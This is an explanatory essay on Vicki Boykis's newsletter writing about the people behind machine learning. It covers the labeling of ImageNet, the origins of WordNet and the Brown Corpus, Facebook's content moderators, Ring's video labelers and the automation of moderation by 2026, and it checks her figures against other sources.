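# Vicki Boykis on the Human Labor Behind Machine Learning

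## Who Vicki Boykis is and where people enter a machine learning system

Vicki Boykis is a machine learning engineer who writes Normcore Tech, a newsletter about the technology industry. In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Since 2017, Boykis has argued that popular accounts of the field leave out many of the people involved, from those who label the examples to the engineers who repair a system once customers depend on it. Boykis (2019) made this case most fully in *Neural nets are just people all the way down*, which traces image recognition back to the people behind its data.

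Boykis was a data science consultant in Philadelphia when she started the newsletter in May 2019. In the first issue, *Welcome to Normcore Tech* (2019), she wrote that somebody had told her she owned the "Normcore Data Science niche", and she thought the description apt. (Normcore is a fashion word for deliberately ordinary clothes.) She promised a few paragraphs and some links twice a week, on technology topics that did not fit into a tweet. According to the footer of later issues, the newsletter aimed to cover what the media and other blogs were missing. In *Hello it's Normcore again* (2023), which revived the newsletter after a break, she described the earlier issues as articles about data tools and neural nets "from a human perspective".

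On her site, Boykis lists earlier jobs at Comcast, Automattic (the company behind WordPress.com), Tumblr and Duo, and then at Mozilla.ai, which she joined in October 2023 to work on large language models. She is now a founding machine learning engineer at a startup she does not name, where she works on recommendation and search. She still sends out her newsletter, and in *Build yourself flowers*, Boykis (2026) pointed readers to a conference keynote about working in a world of generated code. She writes about engineering from her own work experience, but when she writes about the people who label data, she relies mostly on what others have written.

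### Labels and weights

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. The training set is the collection of examples that determines the weights, and a label is the answer that a person attaches to one example. Boykis explains this with an app from the television comedy *Silicon Valley* that classifies photographs of food as "hot dog" or "not hot dog".

The app also exists outside the show. O'Reilly's *"Not hotdog" vs. mission-critical AI applications for the enterprise* reports a training set of 150,000 images, of which 3,000 showed hot dogs. A laptop with one added graphics card went through them 240 times in 80 hours. Before that could start, somebody had to decide what counted as a hot dog and how many pictures of other things to include. Because 147,000 of the images showed other things, a program that always answered "not hot dog" would be right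 on 98 percent of the set but useless. The team dropped one candidate network partly because of this imbalance. Other labels require more specialized knowledge, and according to the same article, Google needed 54 ophthalmologists for a classifier of retinal images.

Boykis writes, incorrectly, that the network compares a new picture with labeled pictures of hot dogs "on a pixel-by-pixel basis". That describes the nearest-neighbor classifier, a much cruder method that stores every training image and copies the label of the closest one. In the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) teach this method as a warm-up, then tell students that, with pixel distances, it "is never used". Pixel distance is a poor guide to what a picture shows. They show three altered versions of a portrait, one with parts covered, one shifted by one pixel and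 one tinted. All three are the same pixel distance from the original, although a person would hardly notice the shift.

What a network does instead is easiest to see in the lecture's toy case, a picture of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2 and three possible labels: cat, dog and ship. The simplest classifier has one weight per pixel for each label. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. With cat weights of 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and a constant of 1.1, the cat score is

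(0.2 × 56) − (0.5 × 231) + (0.1 × 24) + (2.0 × 2) + 1.1 = −96.8.

The dog weights give 437.9, the highest of the three scores, so the output is "dog". If the picture is labeled "cat", the weights are bad, and a formula called the loss function expresses how bad as a single number. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average of that number over all the examples. A neural network stacks many such layers, with a simple non-linear step between them. A procedure called backpropagation works from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the error.

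Once training ends, the pictures are no longer needed. UT Austin's *CS376 Lecture 19* explains that the user of the simple classifier can throw away the whole training set and keep only the weights. The hot dog app on a phone therefore has no stored training pictures to compare a new one with. The labelers' decisions remain only in their combined effect on the weights, so nobody can normally trace a given answer to one person's click. The optimization found the visual cues using the answers people supplied, although Boykis's account might suggest that someone told the network to look for a long pink object in a bun.

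Boykis knew this, because her first essay on the subject, two years before the hot dog example, covers weights and backpropagation. So the pixel comparison looks like a simplification for readers with no background.

### The reply to "Software 2.0"

That first essay, from December 2017, answered Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla. He had just published "Software 2.0", which divides programs into two kinds. In Software 1.0, a programmer writes explicit instructions. In Software 2.0, people state what the program should achieve, typically by supplying inputs with the right outputs, and a computer searches for weights that achieve it. Karpathy argued for the second kind mainly because, for many real problems, collecting examples is much easier than writing the program. Image recognition supports his argument. Li and colleagues tell their students that there is no obvious way to hard-code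 the recognition of a cat, and they recall older attempts to do it by finding edges and corners.

In *Data ex machina*, Boykis began her answer with a project that had gone badly. Her team had to draw conclusions from a stream of log data. When the stream outgrew its database, the engineers upstream moved it to Cassandra, a system built for larger volumes. The analysts could no longer query the data without writing Java, and they waited a long time to get anything useful from it. She concluded that every data project needs data, code that moves or analyzes the data, and human judgment about both, and that a project fails if any of these is neglected. She thought Karpathy was neglecting judgment.

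Boykis divided building a neural network into six steps: data collection, data cleaning, feature selection (deciding which properties of the data the model should use), network design, training and evaluation. The computer, she wrote, "can really only take over at steps four and five". Before that, somebody has to build the systems that gather the data and check whether it is valid, which is harder than people expect, and afterwards somebody has to interpret the output. Even steps four and five require someone who can install the software libraries, understand their data structures and fit the model into a working product. Anyone who has learned all that, she wrote, is "a developer, or at least close to it".

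Her charge against Karpathy is only partly fair. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017) quotes his prediction that many programmers of the future will "collect, clean, manipulate, label, analyze, and visualize data" for neural networks. That covers her first two steps and some of the last. Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)*, the notes on a talk he gave, describes what is left for humans if optimization does most of the coding. One group labels data, while another maintains the tools for finding mislabeled examples and disagreements between labelers. The notes also describe labeling as hard, iterative work, since lane lines differ from country to country and even a traffic light can be ambiguous.

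Boykis and Karpathy agreed that people make the data, but disagreed about how much ordinary programming would survive and about trusting a program that nobody can read. Boykis held that the best way to understand software is to see how somebody wrote it, and asked what happens when no one can explain why a network fails to recognize whether a traffic light is red or green. Karpathy himself had warned that such programs can "silently fail" by absorbing biases from their training data. Boykis thought this warning contradicted his larger claim, but he seems to have considered it a risk worth accepting.

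### The six steps in 2026

Her count of two steps out of six is now too low. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy had an AI coding agent try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent rewrote the training code and settings, ran the training, measured the result and tried again. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by about 11 percent. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used the same system on a model built on company data and reported a 19 percent gain after 37 experiments overnight.

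Software can design and train networks largely by itself, and can do the programming that Boykis thought would keep developers indispensable. Critics told Karpathy that researchers had automated much of this years earlier under the name AutoML. He replied that the older methods were far weaker because they could not write arbitrary code or learn from previous experiments. People also mostly no longer select features for images, since the raw pixel values go straight into the network.

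Evaluation is now split between a person, who chooses the measure, and the agent, which applies it. Karpathy's system depends on a single number that a program can check, a time limit for each experiment, and a plain text file in which he told the agent what to do, what to leave alone and when to stop. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy says more generally that a task suits this approach if a machine can verify success. A machine can verify success at spotting hot dogs only because people have already said which pictures show them.

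The experiment did not involve collecting or cleaning data, so it is not evidence that software has taken over those tasks. But an agent that can write any code can write code to clean data, and models now also generate training examples and evaluate one another's outputs. Boykis's claim that a network cannot create or clean its input data was reasonable in 2017 but is no longer true as stated. Someone still has to decide what the data should be about and which version of it is right.

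### After the model works

Her six steps end with evaluation. Two years later, in *We're still in the steam-powered days of machine learning*, Boykis (2019) described what happens next. Her example is a ride to a restaurant in Philadelphia, which the Lyft app priced at $17.56. She guessed that to set that price, Lyft had to combine the route, the time of day, the number of free drivers, the current demand and probably the weather, all from different sources and continuously updated.

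Any of this can break. One source may write the city as Philadelphia and others as Phila or Philly, and the records do not match until somebody reconciles them. Two feeds may arrive in incompatible formats. A model that was accurate at launch gets worse as new kinds of cases appear or people start to understand the old categories differently, so that its training data no longer matches the world. Boykis wrote that she had spent most of her machine learning career dealing with faulty data and connections. Companies had no common way of handling these problems, and a discussion among programmers about how they put models into service had drawn more than 130 different answers. She compared the field to the age of steam-powered tricycles, when every vehicle was an experiment, and advised companies to monitor their systems closely and keep testing the results.

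This is a practitioner's testimony, and it is good evidence about the daily work. Her broader claim that cleaning is most of data work has less support. She illustrated it with a poll she had run on Twitter, where respondents chose whether to take part. She kept to the general picture in Anaconda's *Human in the Loop* (2023), a podcast episode recorded while she worked at Duo. In it she still described machine learning as in its "steam-powered days" and discussed the human element in how people develop these systems.

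### Three different claims

Boykis's writing on people and machines makes three claims, often together. The first is that people make the choices a model learns from when they decide what to photograph, which categories to use and which label fits. This applies to the hot dog pictures and also to chatbots, where people compare answers so that developers can train the model towards the preferred ones.

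The second claim is that people keep a system running after training. Engineers fix data feeds, and content moderators decide whether users' posts break a platform's rules. Their work may never enter a training set.

The third is that these people are badly paid or get no credit. In the 2019 essay, Boykis describes people around the world labeling images "for cents", and a linguist's wife who helped with his most famous project but is missing from his obituary.

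The claim that machine learning depends on human work and the claim that this work is poorly paid each need their own evidence. Google's ophthalmologists made choices that a model learned from, and they probably did not work for cents. Boykis kept systems running as a professional engineer. A labeler's low wage, however unjust, is not evidence of how much that labeler's clicks shaped the model.

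## The 2019 essay: tracing image recognition back to the people who made its data

Boykis begins with a pair of pajama pants she sewed at school, which took about a month to make and fell apart within five months. She remembered them in 2019, when she read that people still sew every garment in the shops, even a five-dollar T-shirt. The work is hard to automate because fabrics stretch and crease differently, fashion chains constantly change their styles, and the cloth has to be adjusted throughout sewing to keep the pieces aligned. She then watched a video of a robot folding towels so slowly that the footage had been sped up 50 times. She had assumed that machines made her clothes, and she thought other people might not know how much of machine learning was also done by hand.

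The robotics companies Physical Intelligence, in 2024, and Figure, in 2025, later showed robots folding laundry without a comparable speed-up. These robots had learned largely from recordings of people steering robot arms through the task, so they support Boykis's argument better than the slow towel-folding example did. Sewing has proved harder to automate, and in 2025 people at sewing machines still made nearly all clothes.

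After discussing sewing, Boykis traces image recognition software back to ImageNet, a database of labeled pictures, and then to WordNet, the dictionary database that supplied ImageNet's categories. She ends with the Brown Corpus, a million words of American prose from the early 1960s. She concludes that every decision an image recognition network makes "initially rests on a human being" who put something together by hand and chose how to do it.

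### Who labeled ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, who publishes as L. Fei-Fei, started ImageNet when she was a computer scientist at Princeton. Boykis takes the project's history from an article in *Wired*. Li first paid Princeton students $10 an hour to sort pictures, but this was too slow. She switched to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, after a student told her about it. Boykis credits the result to "hundreds of thousands of people" clicking buttons.

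The team's own counts show that Boykis's figure is too high by a factor of four or more. The slides for Li's 2010 talk, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, give more than 25,000 workers for 2008 and 2009. *Where have we been?* (Fei-Fei and Deng, 2017) puts the total at 49,000 workers from 167 countries, and *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) puts it at over 50,000. The *Wired* passage that Boykis herself quotes also gives "tens of thousands".

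Her date for this work, 2007, is probably a year early. According to Li, the team discovered crowdsourcing in the summer of 2008, had no images that July, and had 3 million by December. The 2017 slides date the crowd work from 2007, but the 2010 slides are the better record because they are closer to the events and give running totals.

Li also worked out why a handful of students could never have finished. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures for each, and three people checking every picture at two pictures a second, the job would take 600 million seconds, or about 19 years without a break. She concluded that "no graduate students would want to do this project!" The team also considered letting software do part of the sorting. Li and Deng object that a dataset made by machines can only match the best algorithms of its time. This supports Boykis's thesis better than anything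 in her essay, because no program could yet recognize the objects reliably and the answers had to come from people.

Boykis also makes the workers' job sound smaller than it was. She writes that search engines "rendered the correct images" for WordNet's words, but *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), the paper that introduced the database, put the accuracy of image search at around 10 percent. At the time, search engines relied mostly on captions and tags. The team queried several of them in five languages, and the workers sorted through more than 160 million candidate images to produce a collection of about 14 million.

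### How clicks became labels

A worker on Mechanical Turk saw the name of one category, such as "Burmese cat", with its definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate pictures. The task was to click every picture that contained an example of that category. The workers only accepted or rejected a name that somebody else had chosen, although Boykis describes them as "identifying what the pictures were".

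Workers paid by the task are tempted to click on everything and move on. According to *Wired*, Li's team therefore slipped in pictures with known answers, such as golden retrievers already correctly identified as dogs, to check workers' accuracy. Deng and colleagues do not mention these test pictures in their account of quality control. Li's slides show another safeguard, a quiz on the definition, since some WordNet senses are easy to miss. For instance, one meaning of "keyboard" is a board with hooks for hanging keys.

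Even careful workers make mistakes, so the team asked several people about each picture and counted their votes. Suppose each worker is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent. The majority of three workers is right if all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), a total probability of 89.6 percent. With five workers, the majority is right 94.2 percent of the time.

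Deng and colleagues varied the number of voters per picture, because some categories are harder than others. For each category, they had at least ten people vote on a sample of pictures. They used those votes to estimate how likely a picture was to be correct after any combination of yes and no votes. Two yes votes and no objection meant 97 percent confidence for "cat" but only 83 percent for "Burmese cat". Workers then voted on each remaining picture until the confidence passed a set threshold. A separate group checked 80 categories of mammals and vehicles and found 99.7 percent of the pictures correct.

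This arithmetic depends on the workers' errors being independent. If some kind of picture misleads most people, so that each worker is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of five is right 32 percent of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

In their full report, Yang and colleagues give examples from ImageNet's categories of people. For "Bahamian", the search engines returned the most distinctive pictures, of people in traditional costume, and workers agreed on those. Most Bahamians wear such clothes only on special occasions. "Ancient" was supposed to mean a person from ancient times, but some workers did not read the definition and approved pictures of old artifacts. Yang and colleagues then trained a network on 143 of the categories of people. It recognized the "ancient" pictures 89 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent across all the categories. Its accuracy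 on "ancient" was high because it had learned the workers' mistake, so the score did not reveal the problem.

### Where the categories came from

Boykis asks who decided that "pizza" and "pizza pie" are the same thing and that Sicilian pizza is a kind of pizza. It was a group of psychologists and linguists at Princeton, who began WordNet in 1985. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) explains that they represented each meaning by a synset, a set of words that share it. "Board" and "plank" form one synset, and "board" and "committee" form another. They placed synset x under synset y if native English speakers would accept the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y". By the time of that paper, they had sorted about 95,600 words and phrases into 70,100 meanings.

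People did make these choices, as Boykis says, but the Princeton group made them to test theories about how the mind stores words. It had no reason to care whether a photograph could capture a word's meaning. "Philanthropist" belongs in a dictionary, for example, but no photograph can show that somebody is one. ImageNet's makers took over the group's nouns and set out to illustrate them all.

Boykis found that the obituary of George Miller, the linguist who led WordNet, didn't mention his wife. But Katherine Miller, presumably his wife, is an author of the 1993 paper and of an earlier one, in which Miller, Fellbaum and colleagues thank eight other lexicographers and programmers by name.

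### The Brown Corpus

The step from WordNet to the Brown Corpus is the weakest in the essay. Boykis introduces the corpus as the next layer without saying what WordNet took from it. Miller and colleagues name two published thesauruses, *The Synonym Finder* and *Roget's*, as their tools. The documented connection with the corpus runs in the opposite direction. For *A Semantic Concordance*, Miller, Leacock and colleagues went through the text of the Brown Corpus and linked its words to meanings in the existing WordNet. WordNet's compilers may also have taken words from the corpus, which would make Boykis right, but she offers no evidence that they did.

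The corpus was also somewhat less handmade than Boykis describes. W. Nelson Francis and Henry Kučera of Brown University compiled it in 1963 and 1964 from books, magazines, newspapers and other texts. Boykis quotes a Wikipedia passage that gives the publication date and says each word is tagged with its part of speech, as if the tags had been there from the start. In a later preface to their *Manual of Information* (1964), Francis and Kučera explain that Brown finished the tagged version only in 1979. ICAME's *The LOB tagging suite*, which covers a similar project on British English, dates the tagging of the Brown corpus to 1971–78 and describes it as automatic. A program called TAGGIT assigned the tags and got roughly 77 percent of the words right. So a machine was already doing some of the labeling at the supposed bottom layer, while people wrote its rules and corrected its errors.

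Boykis admits that her source does not mention graduate students, but thinks it "safe to say" that they probably helped compile the corpus. By the end of the essay she presents this guess as fact, describing "graduate students prowling newspaper clippings in the 1960s". VARIENG's *The Standard Corpus of Present-Day Edited American English (the Brown Corpus)*, a reference page from the University of Helsinki, names five people who worked on the original corpus, among them Anne Robb Taylor and Mary Lois Marckworth, and four more who worked on the tagging. It does not give their positions, so Boykis may well be right about the students.

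Her thesis mostly holds even if this last step is wrong, because the step from ImageNet to WordNet is well supported and is the one that caused problems.

### Labels for people

ImageNet had 2,832 categories of people, inherited from WordNet. The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen brought them to public attention in 2019. In *Excavating AI*, they describe ImageNet pictures of a child in sunglasses, labeled "failure, loser", and a pregnant woman asleep in an airplane seat, labeled "snob". Boykis quotes their argument that a training set has three layers (the overall scheme of categories, the individual categories and the labeled pictures) and that politics enters at every layer.

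To show the effect, they trained a network only on the person categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, a face detector found the faces and the network labeled each one. Boykis repeats some results from press reports, in which the network labeled one man an "orphan" and another a "nonsmoker".

ImageNet Roulette is good evidence of what ImageNet's person categories contained, but weak evidence about the image recognition software in use at the time. Most research used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which described people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. ImageNet Roulette's network was trained only on person categories, so it had to give everyone one of those labels. Crawford and Paglen wrote that the odd results were "by design".

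Boykis ends with the ImageNet team's own review, remarking that the repair, like the sewing, was starting by hand. She presents the review as a response to the controversy, but the team had started it in September 2018 and closed downloads of the full database in January 2019, well before the publicity. Twelve graduate students went through the 2,832 categories and flagged 1,593 as unsafe. Boykis quotes this as the number of "offensive" categories, but it also includes those that Yang and colleagues called merely "sensitive", such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", which might offend if misapplied. Mechanical Turk workers then rated the other 1,239 from 1 to 5 by how easily they could picture each one, and only 158 scored 4 or more.

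The team removed the rest from the official database and gave the number as 2,702 in its announcement (ImageNet, 2021). However, 2,832 minus 158 is 2,674, which is also the figure in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024). Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 image recognition models from a large public library, all trained on some version of the full database. Only one was trained on the repaired version, although 20 were newer than the repair. Another 24 were trained on the official 2011 version, which was no longer available on ImageNet's site, and 38 were trained on copies that Google and Microsoft kept for themselves.

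The repaired version also has problems. Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 pictures from the deleted categories that had survived under other labels. Every picture under "rapper" showed a Black man. "Stranger" was still a category, although a person is a stranger only in relation to someone else. Crawford was judging the repair of a dataset she had already criticized, and her objection to sorting people by appearance would apply to any list of categories. But the count of models does not depend on that objection. A dataset's makers cannot undo a bad decision in copies that others have already made.

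### Systems that learn without labels

Boykis's conclusion covers all neural networks, but some learn without labels. Thirteen days after the essay, she wrote about one in the Normcore Tech issue *I spent $1 billion and all I got was a Rubik's cube* (2019). OpenAI had trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a score for the results. Nobody had labeled the hand's movements good or bad. It practiced in a simulation for the equivalent of about 10,000 years. The real hand then solved the cube 60 percent of the time, and 20 percent of the time from the hardest starting positions. Boykis was interested in the publicity and in why Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI, and she did not connect the robot hand with her essay.

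She could reply that people chose the cube, built the simulation and decided what would earn points. They did, and that is enough to support her thesis, since she claims only that decisions "initially" rest on a human being. But it makes the thesis much less interesting, because every machine, including a thermostat, rests on human choices in that sense. The ImageNet story is striking because people looked at the pictures one by one, millions of times over. With the robot hand, people set the rules once and the program generated its own training data.

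The difference matters when looking for the source of an error. A careless click affects only one picture and other voters can correct it, whereas a badly chosen score affects everything the hand learns, with no vote to correct it.

Many networks learn by predicting a hidden part of a picture or the next word of a text, so the data already contains the answers. People took those photographs and wrote those sentences, usually with no idea that a network would learn from them. "People all the way down" fairly describes where this material comes from, but it no longer means that someone labeled it.

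### What others had already written

Others had looked for the people behind the data before Boykis. Earlier in 2019, the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri had published *Ghost Work*, a book about people who do small online tasks that customers often think are done by software. Gray and Suri surveyed and interviewed workers in the United States and India, and reported how the workers found tasks, what happened when a client refused to pay and how they helped one another. Boykis interviewed nobody and does not mention the book. She adds an account that traces image recognition layer by layer, from a phone app back to a dictionary project of the 1980s, in a form that a reader with no background can follow.

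Academic researchers soon proposed doing the same thing systematically. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) called for histories of machine learning datasets, based on documents, interviews with the makers and observation in laboratories. They argued that once a dataset is in general use, researchers forget the decisions that went into it and treat it as neutral. They modeled their proposal on *Excavating AI* and do not cite Boykis. Such research would catch mistakes like hers about the number of workers and the age of the tags.

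Boykis writes almost nothing in the essay about pay and conditions beyond the words "for cents" and the $10 an hour that the Princeton students got. She does not say what a Mechanical Turk worker could earn in an hour, or whether a worker could appeal when a client rejected the work. Crawford and Paglen do give the workers' pace, an average of 50 images a minute.

The ImageNet team had raised the matter itself, half as a joke. One of Li's slides from 2010 reads, "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?" The next slides show a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, with the typical income of a Stanford graduate student marked. The survey gives some idea of who the workers were, but not of what ImageNet paid them. The 2017 slides end with a list of 34 named contributors, friends and advisers, including Andrej Karpathy, followed by a single entry for "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers".

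## Case reports: the people who keep online systems running

Four months before the ImageNet essay, Boykis wrote about online workers whose pay and conditions reporters had described in detail. In *Bearing the internet on our shoulders*, Boykis (2019) brings together the cases of an early online community, Facebook's content moderators, and programmers who maintain software the internet depends on.

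Echo, short for East Coast Hang-Out, was an online community that Stacy Horn started in New York about 30 years before the essay. Boykis takes the story from Claire Evans's book *Broad Band*. Horn recruited members one at a time at parties and art openings, and taught them the commands in her apartment. She asked women what kept them offline, then opened a room for women only and another where members could report abuse directly to her. Half of Echo's members were women, at a time when women made up at most 15 percent of internet users. Boykis credits Horn's careful planning and moderation. The one-at-a-time recruiting may explain as much, and no platform with billions of users can copy it.

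Eric Raymond, a veteran of open-source software, coined the term "load-bearing internet person" for a programmer who maintains the software for a critical service without an organization or a budget behind them. He excludes maintainers supported by a university or government agency, because the load he means is the stress of being alone with the job. In Linux Journal's *Loadsharers*, Raymond estimates that there are about 1,000 such people worldwide.

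Boykis extends the term to hundreds of thousands of people, including anyone who asks a rude person to leave a chat room or remembers a birthday on Twitter. The term doesn't fit Facebook's moderators well, because they had an employer, a supervisor and some 15,000 colleagues, and if one quit, another would review the next post. They resemble Raymond's maintainers mainly in that few users know they exist.

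### The moderators' pay and working day

Boykis takes her figures on moderators from Casey Newton's June 2019 report for *The Verge* about a site in Tampa, Florida, run by the contractor Cognizant. She quotes a two-year, $200 million contract with Facebook and pay as low as $28,800 a year. Moderators got two short breaks, lunch, and nine minutes of "wellness" time a day for when the work overwhelmed them. Her figures match the passages reproduced in CRN's *Cognizant Getting $200M From Facebook To Moderate Violent Content*. The contract figure is the least well supported, since it came from one former employee and Cognizant did not publish its moderation revenue. The pay and the nine minutes also appear in Newton's earlier report from Phoenix, *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019).

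The contract is hard to compare with a moderator's salary because Boykis does not say how many people it paid for. At $100 million a year, it would cover only about 3,500 such salaries. Newton offers a better comparison with the median Facebook employee, who earned $240,000, more than eight times as much as a moderator. The moderators' $15 an hour was still slightly better than other local pay, at $4 above Arizona's minimum wage and more than most call center work paid in Tampa.

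Boykis also mentions Keith Utley, a Tampa moderator who died of a heart attack, in a way that suggests the work killed him. What caused the heart attack remains unknown. His former coworkers described severe stress, but Cognizant said there was no sign that his condition was work-related. According to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, Newton's story gave no details of his health history.

Newton describes the work through a Phoenix moderator he calls Miguel, who judged up to 400 posts a day, spending under 30 seconds on each. For every post, Miguel had to decide whether it broke the rules and then choose the correct reason. Facebook had 50 or 60 of his roughly 1,500 weekly decisions audited and set a target of 95 percent agreement. With 50 audited decisions, three disagreements are enough to miss the target, and people could lose their jobs over a handful of errors a week. A moderator who agreed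 with the auditors 97 percent of the time would still miss the target by chance in almost one week out of five.

Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees in Phoenix, where about 1,000 people moderated for Facebook, and 12 more in Tampa. They had to break nondisclosure agreements to talk to him, so they were probably unhappier than their colleagues. Their accounts are still good evidence about wages, breaks and targets, because these were company rules, which a few witnesses can establish. The interviews also show that panic attacks, drug use and fights at work happened, but not how often, either at these two sites or across the more than 20 moderation sites Facebook had around the world.

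Miguel's workload, at least, seems to have been ordinary. NYU Stern's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020) reports that users and software flagged more than three million items a day on Facebook, which had about 15,000 reviewers. That is about 200 items per reviewer per day, or about 280 if each reviewer works five days a week.

### Three remedies

Boykis proposes that we recognize and thank these people, formalize their roles, pay them properly, and do more of the work ourselves.

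Publicity had some effect. Facebook promised moderators another $3 an hour and better psychological screening. Cognizant then decided to leave content moderation, as Newton reported in *Facebook content moderation vendor quits the business after Verge investigations* (2019). But the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found that TikTok and Facebook's parent company, Meta, still generally hired moderators through intermediaries. One was Sama, whose Kenyan workers also labeled harmful text for OpenAI. Doctors have diagnosed former Sama moderators with work-related post-traumatic stress disorder. Sama called the allegations about its treatment of workers "disappointing and inaccurate".

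The second remedy suits Raymond's maintainers better than it suits moderators. Facebook's moderators already had a formal job, with a title ("process executive"), timed breaks and a weekly score. NYU Stern demanded specifically that the platforms stop outsourcing the work. The maintainers had no employer. Raymond asked people in the technology industry to pledge $30 a month each, so that 160 pledges would give one maintainer about $5,000 a month. He had a personal stake, because treatment for an injured ankle threatened his savings. Supporting all 1,000 maintainers would take 160,000 pledges, and he expected to have a few hundred at most by the time readers saw his article. Five years after Boykis's essay, one reader commenting on the Linux news site LWN had seen no significant uptake, though this is only one person's impression (jnareb, 2024, *Load-Bearing Internet People / Loadsharers*).

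Boykis's third remedy works against her second, because a platform that can count on free help has less reason to pay for it. She could reply that the remedies apply to different tasks, since people should be paid to watch a beheading but don't want wages for a birthday greeting. But her examples of unpaid help include moderating a Facebook group, which saves Facebook work it might otherwise have to pay for.

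### Ring and the "Ironies of Automation"

*Good Rings don't scale* (Boykis, 2020) discusses Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. Boykis had once interviewed for a data job there, and became uneasy when she learned that employees got a free doorbell, because her coworkers might be able to see its video. Under the heading "Systems are still only people, but harder", she argues that Ring is still people watching you, except that they now watch the system that watches you.

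Boykis supports this with "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which she knew through a summary by the blogger Adrian Colyer. Automation leaves people to check that the machine works and to take over when it doesn't. Operators who rarely do the task themselves get worse at it, yet they have to step in when something has gone wrong and the task is hardest. An automated system therefore needs operators with more skill than a manual one does, but gives them less practice. Boykis adds that a connected doorbell consists of many separate services, any of which can fail or let in an attacker.

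This is a good argument, but it does not explain what happened at Ring. Boykis quotes The Intercept (2019), which reported that from 2016 Ring gave its team in Ukraine access to every video from every customer's camera. She leaves out a large part of the reason, which is that Ring's software was bad at recognizing objects, and customers complained of alerts about passing cars and falling leaves. "Data operators" in Ukraine therefore drew boxes around people and objects in the videos and labeled them to train the software. Because they were still training it, they were not losing their skills to it. The passage she omitted would have been a good example for her ImageNet essay, published three months earlier.

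The Intercept relied on two anonymous sources, an internal document and job advertisements. The Information had already investigated the Ukrainian operation, interviewing 24 current and former employees. Ring told The Intercept that it labeled only videos that customers had posted publicly or had given written permission to use.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later sued Ring, and its account largely reconciles the two versions. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), Ring introduced those limits only in early 2018. Before September 2017, every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch any customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. According to the complaint, Ring also had not properly obtained consent for some uses of the videos, including labeling people and objects to train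 algorithms.

The FTC also casts doubt on a figure in Boykis's essay. She quotes a letter from Ring saying it had received four complaints in four years about employees' access to videos. In the summer of 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women. When a coworker reported him, her supervisor at first told her this was normal for an engineer. Ring had no basic way to detect such spying before February 2019, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how often it happened.

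These are allegations from a case that Ring settled, and ITPro's *Amazon's Ring agrees to $5.8m settlement* quotes Ring's denial that it broke the law. The FTC sent customers 117,044 refunds averaging about $48. EPIC's *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for "Egregious Violations of Users' Privacy"* (2023) reports that the settlement also required Ring to delete models and algorithms derived from the unlawfully reviewed videos. The FTC thus considered deleting the videos alone insufficient, because the software had been trained on them. Neither the order nor the reporters' interviews can show how much the Ukrainian labels improved that software.

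### When moderators' decisions become training data

Meta trains its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* report from June 2026. Whenever someone like Miguel judged a post, he produced a labeled example with the post, a verdict and a reason. Boykis described moderators as people who keep a platform bearable, and some of them were also producing training data for the software that would replace them.

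Their decisions are imperfect labels. Miguel complained to Newton that accuracy only meant agreement with the auditor, so if they both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision counted as correct. As with ImageNet's votes, having many reviewers corrects individual mistakes but not shared ones. Labels can also become wrong when the rules change. Facebook had always removed "I hate all men", but in January 2019 it began to allow the sentence from someone who had just been through a breakup. Any earlier decision to remove such a post became a wrong label, and somebody has to notice that before a model learns from it.

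### Moderation in 2026

Boykis's 2019 claim that "there is no algorithm for any of this yet", which she illustrated with sarcasm detection, is out of date. By June 2026, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that Meta used to give to people. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that the company wanted to raise this to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents the figure as a share of staff instead of review requests.

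According to The Decoder, Meta says its models make 13 percent fewer errors than people and catch 10 percent more violations, but one insider says the models still remove harmless posts and get too little oversight. The percentages come from Meta's own tests, which required someone at Meta to decide the right answers.

TikTok publishes figures that outsiders can compare over time. In the last quarter of 2025, software removed 152.6 million of the 175.3 million videos that TikTok took down, or 87 percent, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. In the next quarter it removed 178.0 million of 184.0 million, or 97 percent, according to APP's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* (2026). The number removed without automation fell from 22.7 million to 6.0 million. TikTok later restored 4.8 percent of the removed videos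 in both quarters, so by that rough measure wrongful removals did not become more common. The figures leave out harmful videos that nobody caught and videos that a moderator watched and left up, so people may still do a larger share of the reviewing than of the removals.

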